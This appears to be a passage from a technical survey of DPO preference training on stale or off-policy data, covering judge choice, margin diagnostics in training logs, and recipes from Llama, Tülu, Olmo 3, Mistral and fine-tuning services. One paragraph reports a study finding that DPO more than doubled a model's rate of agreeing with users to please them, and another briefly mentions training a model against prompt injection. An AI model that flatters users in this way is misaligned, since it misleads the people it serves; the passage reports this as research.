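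The strongest evidence favours using a separate judge. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma 2B, using either the DPO model's implicit reward or an explicit reward model to label the new answers. Both judges were trained on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after ordinary DPO, 11.1% after iterative DPO with the implicit reward, and 13.9% with the explicit reward model.

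Zhang, Zhou and Cai found a similar gap with Pythia 2.8B after three rounds, using a larger model to measure true quality. The average win rate was 66.8% with an implicit judge and 72.7% with an explicit one, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. So in both experiments, a model labelling its own answers improved on ordinary DPO, but a separate judge produced a much larger gain.

A separate judge's reliability depends on its training. When the researchers reversed each label with 30% probability, iterative DPO with the explicit judge still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. At 45%, where the labels carry almost no information, iterative DPO fell to 11.3% and offline DPO to 37.6%. The judge had learned from the bad labels, and each round trained the policy on more of its mistakes. An old dataset with unreliable labels is therefore a poor basis for any judge, whether that is a separate model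 or the model's own reward margin.

Using a small language model as the judge doesn't solve this problem. Another test treated a 7-billion-parameter model's judgements as correct. An instruction-tuned Gemma 2B matched them 52.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for an explicit reward model trained on preference pairs.

### Reading margins in a training log

A DPO training log typically shows the average β-scaled margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin. If the average rises, the policy is separating winners from losers more widely than the reference model does, at least on some pairs. An engineer can conclude that the optimiser is working and that the labels probably weren't swapped in the pipeline. A margin that stays near zero suggests that the learning rate is too low or that something is broken.

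Margins on training pairs rise even when the labels are random, so a rising margin doesn't show that the model has learned anything general. The margin can also rise while the winners become less likely, if the losers' probabilities fall faster. Even when the margin is positive, the policy may give the winner a lower probability than the loser. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that this depends on the reference model. If the reference model's log-probability is 20 lower for the winner than for the loser, and the margin before multiplication by β is 7, the policy's log-probability for the winner is still 13 lower, which makes the loser over 400,000 times as likely.

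Margins on held-out pairs are more informative, but an average can hide a decline on most of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained on high-influence pairs, where the average held-out margin kept rising after the held-out loss had begun to worsen. Suppose a log covers four held-out pairs:

| | Scaled margins | Average margin | Average loss | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
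| Earlier | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| Later | 5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1 of 4 |

One pair has pulled up the average margin, while the model now ranks the other three wrongly. The problem shows up in the loss, because a margin of 5 lowers it barely more than a margin of 3. An engineer should therefore plot held-out loss and accuracy beside the margin, and plot the winners' and losers' log-ratios separately.

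Very large margins can be a sign of overconfidence. A scaled margin of 5 implies that 99.3% of labellers would choose the winner. If labellers on the dataset typically agree about 75% of the time, the ideal margin is near 1.1, and an average of 5 greatly overstates their agreement.

Comparing margins between rounds requires a fixed reference model. When a method makes the current policy the new reference, every logged margin returns to zero. If a pair ends the first round at 1.0 and the second at 0.4, its margin relative to the original SFT model has grown to 1.4, assuming β is unchanged. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), which trains models with DPO in successive stages, avoids this confusion by measuring every stage against the same base model.

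Even a carefully measured margin on old held-out pairs only measures how a policy ranks answers it may no longer write. Tang and colleagues found that policies that wrote better answers could be worse at ranking such pairs. To learn whether the answers are improving, an engineer has to sample new answers from the current policy at intervals and have a judge outside the training loop compare them with earlier answers.

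## How the makers of released models handle ageing data

Developers who release a model often publish a technical report on how they trained it. These reports show which practices the developers found worthwhile, but they rarely isolate the effect of old data, because a new batch of answers usually comes with a better model, new prompts and new labels.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta collected human preferences for Llama 2 in weekly batches. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. Before each new round of training, Meta gathered comparisons of answers from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of answers it wasn't trained on. *Llama 2* cites earlier research for this claim and doesn't report its own measurement.

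Meta trained Llama 2 without DPO. It first fine-tuned the model on whichever of several sampled answers the reward model scored highest, and later added PPO. Fresh preference comparisons therefore kept the reward model up to date but did not train the policy directly.

Meta also kept older data. It trained its reward models partly on public comparisons of other models' answers, saw no harm from them, and thought they might make the reward models harder to exploit. When Meta fine-tuned the third version of its chat model only on answers from the second, the model got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and says this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

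Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human comparisons. In every round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. The answers in those batches came from the best models of previous rounds, so they were closer to what the new policy would write. This division makes sense if old comparisons still show what people prefer but no longer resemble the policy's answers. Meta presents it as a design choice, not as the result of an experiment.

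Even the latest pairs were only roughly on-policy. Each round started again from the pre-trained model, and the two answers in a pair came from different models, which could differ in training data and strengths. Annotators also edited some of the winning answers to improve them.

Meta discarded pairs whose answers were too similar, keeping only those in which annotators rated the winner "better" or "significantly better". It also added a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2 to keep the winners' probabilities from falling. PPO, which would have used fresh answers throughout, needed more computation than DPO and performed worse, especially at following instructions. Xu and colleagues found that PPO performed better, but their DPO runs didn't have Meta's six rounds of new human labels.

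### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its models. For most preference pairs in *Tulu 3* (2024), four models from a large pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers. The highest-rated answer became the winner, and a random lower-rated one became the loser.

Ai2 also made some pairs in which Tülu's own SFT model wrote one of the answers. The dataset labelled on-policy has 19,444 of these pairs, about 7% of the 271,409 used for the 8-billion-parameter model. In a test with the same prompts, including the model's own answers gave a higher average benchmark score than using only other models' answers. The test didn't include pairs in which Tülu had written both answers.

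Other experiments in the report are more directly relevant to old datasets. Ai2's final mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8B model and by 3.3 points on the 70B model. The developers suspect that the gap was wider for the larger model because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the one they were training. But the new mixture was also much larger and had different prompts.

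In a fairer comparison, researchers kept the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other public datasets but replaced the answers and labels. The new versions produced better models than the originals. This shows that rebuilding an old dataset can improve the models trained on it, but not how much of the gain comes from newer answers, because the judge changed too.

Reusing old answers more intensively did not help. Ai2 expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing its answers in more ways, but the average score stayed about the same. In one experiment with DPO on UltraFeedback, using log-ratios averaged over each answer's tokens, a single pass over the data raised an early model's score from 55.7 to 57.3. Three passes with the same settings lowered it to 53.4.

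Ai2 used DPO for preferences largely because it took less machine time than online training with PPO. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. PPO's scores were similar but slightly lower, though Ai2 hadn't tuned it or its reward model much. Ai2 kept PPO for a final stage on mathematics and precise instructions, where a program could check the answers. That stage raised the 8B model's average score from 64.4 to 64.8 and the 70B model's from 75.9 to 76.0.

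The final stage also used slightly old answers on purpose. Generation and training ran at the same time, and the policy always trained on the second-latest batch. Ai2 kept this delay constant to make runs easier to reproduce.

### Olmo 3

For its next models, Ai2 relied more on answers from outside models. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies the delta learning method of Geng and colleagues. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 32B generated every preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. Olmo generated neither, so the pairs were off-policy from the start.

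Training on the fixed preference pairs still helped the 7B reasoning model, whose average score on ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO. Reinforcement learning brought the average to 71.9 when it directly followed SFT and to 74.1 when it followed DPO. Each score comes from one evaluation run, but the results suggest that a low-compute DPO stage on fixed pairs can remain worthwhile when a longer online stage follows it.

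The winning answers helped only when paired with the weaker model's answers. When Ai2 ran further SFT on the winning answers alone, an earlier version of the model dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised the same version from 70.3 to 72.9.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, the developers first tried to update the preference data from the previous generation, OLMo 2. They used newer models to write the answers and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows the 7B model's average on nine benchmarks.

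| Preference pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| New answers and a new judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the loser | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

Training on newer answers alone gave no improvement over the old dataset. Ai2 suspects that the new models were all so capable that the preferred and rejected answers hardly differed. Scores rose once the developers deliberately made the rejected answers worse. A developer who replaces an old dataset to remove outdated answers may therefore also lose a useful contrast between preferred and rejected ones.

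Ai2 treated the number of preference pairs as a setting to tune, much as others choose when to stop training. Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising at that point.

Later training can undo what a model learned from fixed pairs. The 32B reasoning model's AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 after DPO, then fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning. A longer reinforcement learning run, released as Olmo 3.1, brought the score back to 69.1. Over the same period, the model's score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 80.6 after DPO to 93.8.

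Unwanted effects can last longer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7B model agreed with users to please them. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the Qwen3 pairs produced more of this behaviour than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. Nobody had chosen the pairs to reward agreement, so a developer who reuses pairs from other models may pass on traits that benchmark averages don't reveal.

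Developers also keep using fixed pairs because generating new answers is slow, as Ai2's figures show. In a typical reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3, each step took about 1,000 seconds. Training took only 125 of those, and the training processors spent the rest waiting for the policy to finish writing its answers. Ai2 now updates the policy's parameters while the policy is partway through an answer, so the end of an answer can come from a newer policy than the beginning. This made generation up to four times faster without reducing accuracy.

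### Recipes from 2026

Developers in 2026 use DPO at different points in training. Mistral describes its recipe for three small models in *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026). *Thomson* (2026) covers legal and news research models built on an existing open model. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training models to use special markers that separate the parts of a prompt.

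| Model | Order of training stages | Source of the preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 Instruct | SFT, online DPO | The current policy |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | SFT, GRPO, online DPO | The current policy |
| Thomson | Two stages of DPO, reinforcement learning | Other models and the model in training |
| LLMON | SFT, five stages of GRPO, DPO | The model in training |

Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO, but gives no figures for the comparison. Its reward model estimates the probability that each answer in a pair is better, and the loss weights both possible orderings by these probabilities, so a near-tie has less effect than a clear win.

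Mistral found fresh answers particularly useful against faults the model itself had developed, such as repeating text endlessly. If an answer starts to loop during training, the system automatically labels it as the rejected answer. A dataset written by other models might contain no examples of this fault.

Online DPO is the last training stage for Mistral's reasoning models. GRPO had left them good at hard problems but weaker in conversation, and online DPO clearly improved the 8B and 14B versions on chat benchmarks. The 3B version didn't improve much on public tests, but Mistral released the DPO-trained model because it did better in internal human evaluations. Because DPO comes last, no later stage can reduce its effects, as one did with Olmo 3's AlpacaEval score.

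Thomson's developers put DPO first because they consider off-policy pairs a cheaper way to teach things like the model's identity and output format, though they regard reinforcement learning on the model's own answers as the most direct method. In one part of the data, several open models answer each prompt and a judge ranks the answers. The best answer becomes the winner, and the loser is either the second-best answer or, if the model in training ranked third or lower, that model's own answer. Using the model's own answer as the loser exposes its current faults without requiring it to write a good answer.

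They also skipped a separate SFT stage, because SFT quickly damaged the model's general abilities in their tests. Instead, they added a likelihood term to the DPO loss and varied its weight by dataset. They gave it a large weight where the winners were reliable examples to copy, such as strictly factual answers, and little or none where the winners were better only in style. The same adjustment would suit an old dataset in which only some winners are still worth imitating.

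The LLMON recipe uses DPO only for injection, where text inside a prompt is made to look like an instruction. After GRPO on about 169,000 prompts, the model trains on roughly 1,000 of its own injection pairs, which takes about 31 updates at 32 pairs per update. If the model wrote all the pairs just before this stage, none were more than about 30 updates old when it trained on them, which is well within the range that was harmless in semi-online experiments. Those experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

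DPO also remains a standard step right after SFT. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this order for a Japanese model family, whose developers built a separate set of preference pairs for each of two model sizes. Other recipes have no preference stage. Ai2's developers note that most recent open projects to build reasoning models had left it out, and they released a version of Olmo 3 that went directly from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

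All these recipes come from developers who release their models' weights. The leading closed developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally don't publish where their preference pairs come from, how often they replace those pairs, or whether they use DPO for their main models. The open recipes may therefore be a poor guide to how the strongest models are trained on preferences.

### Fine-tuning services

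Companies that don't run their own training can upload a file of preference pairs to a paid service, which trains a model on them with DPO. The data are normally stale, because the file stays the same throughout training and may already be old when the company uploads it.

Together AI's fine-tuning service takes a file with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer on each line. The format has no field for which model wrote an answer or when. In its guide, the company recommends DPO for refining a model that already works, and suggests pairing examples of a specific fault with the desired behaviour. The guide has no advice about the age of the data.

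Together AI addresses a related problem, in which the preference data are far from what the base model saw in pre-training. It advises customers to run SFT on the preferred answers first, then continue with DPO from the resulting model, and says this usually works noticeably better than DPO alone on unfamiliar tasks. The advice is close to the remedy Rafailov and colleagues proposed for pairs from an unknown source. However, the SFT step carries a risk, since further SFT on the preferred answers lowered an early Olmo 3 model's score by nearly 6 points.

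Together AI's service reports the share of pairs ranked correctly, the KL divergence from the reference model, and separate log-probabilities for preferred and rejected answers. It can also stop a run when the loss on held-out pairs levels off, although Rafailov and colleagues found the loss to be a poor guide to answer quality.

OpenAI also offers DPO as a service. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used it to train GPT-4.1 mini on sets of 438 pairs, with three passes over each set and no SFT beforehand. The service let users choose β, and the paper tried values from 0.05 to 2.

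Together AI lets customers start a new fine-tuning job from the model that an earlier job produced. A customer willing to pay for new answers and labels could therefore run iterative DPO by uploading a new file for each round.
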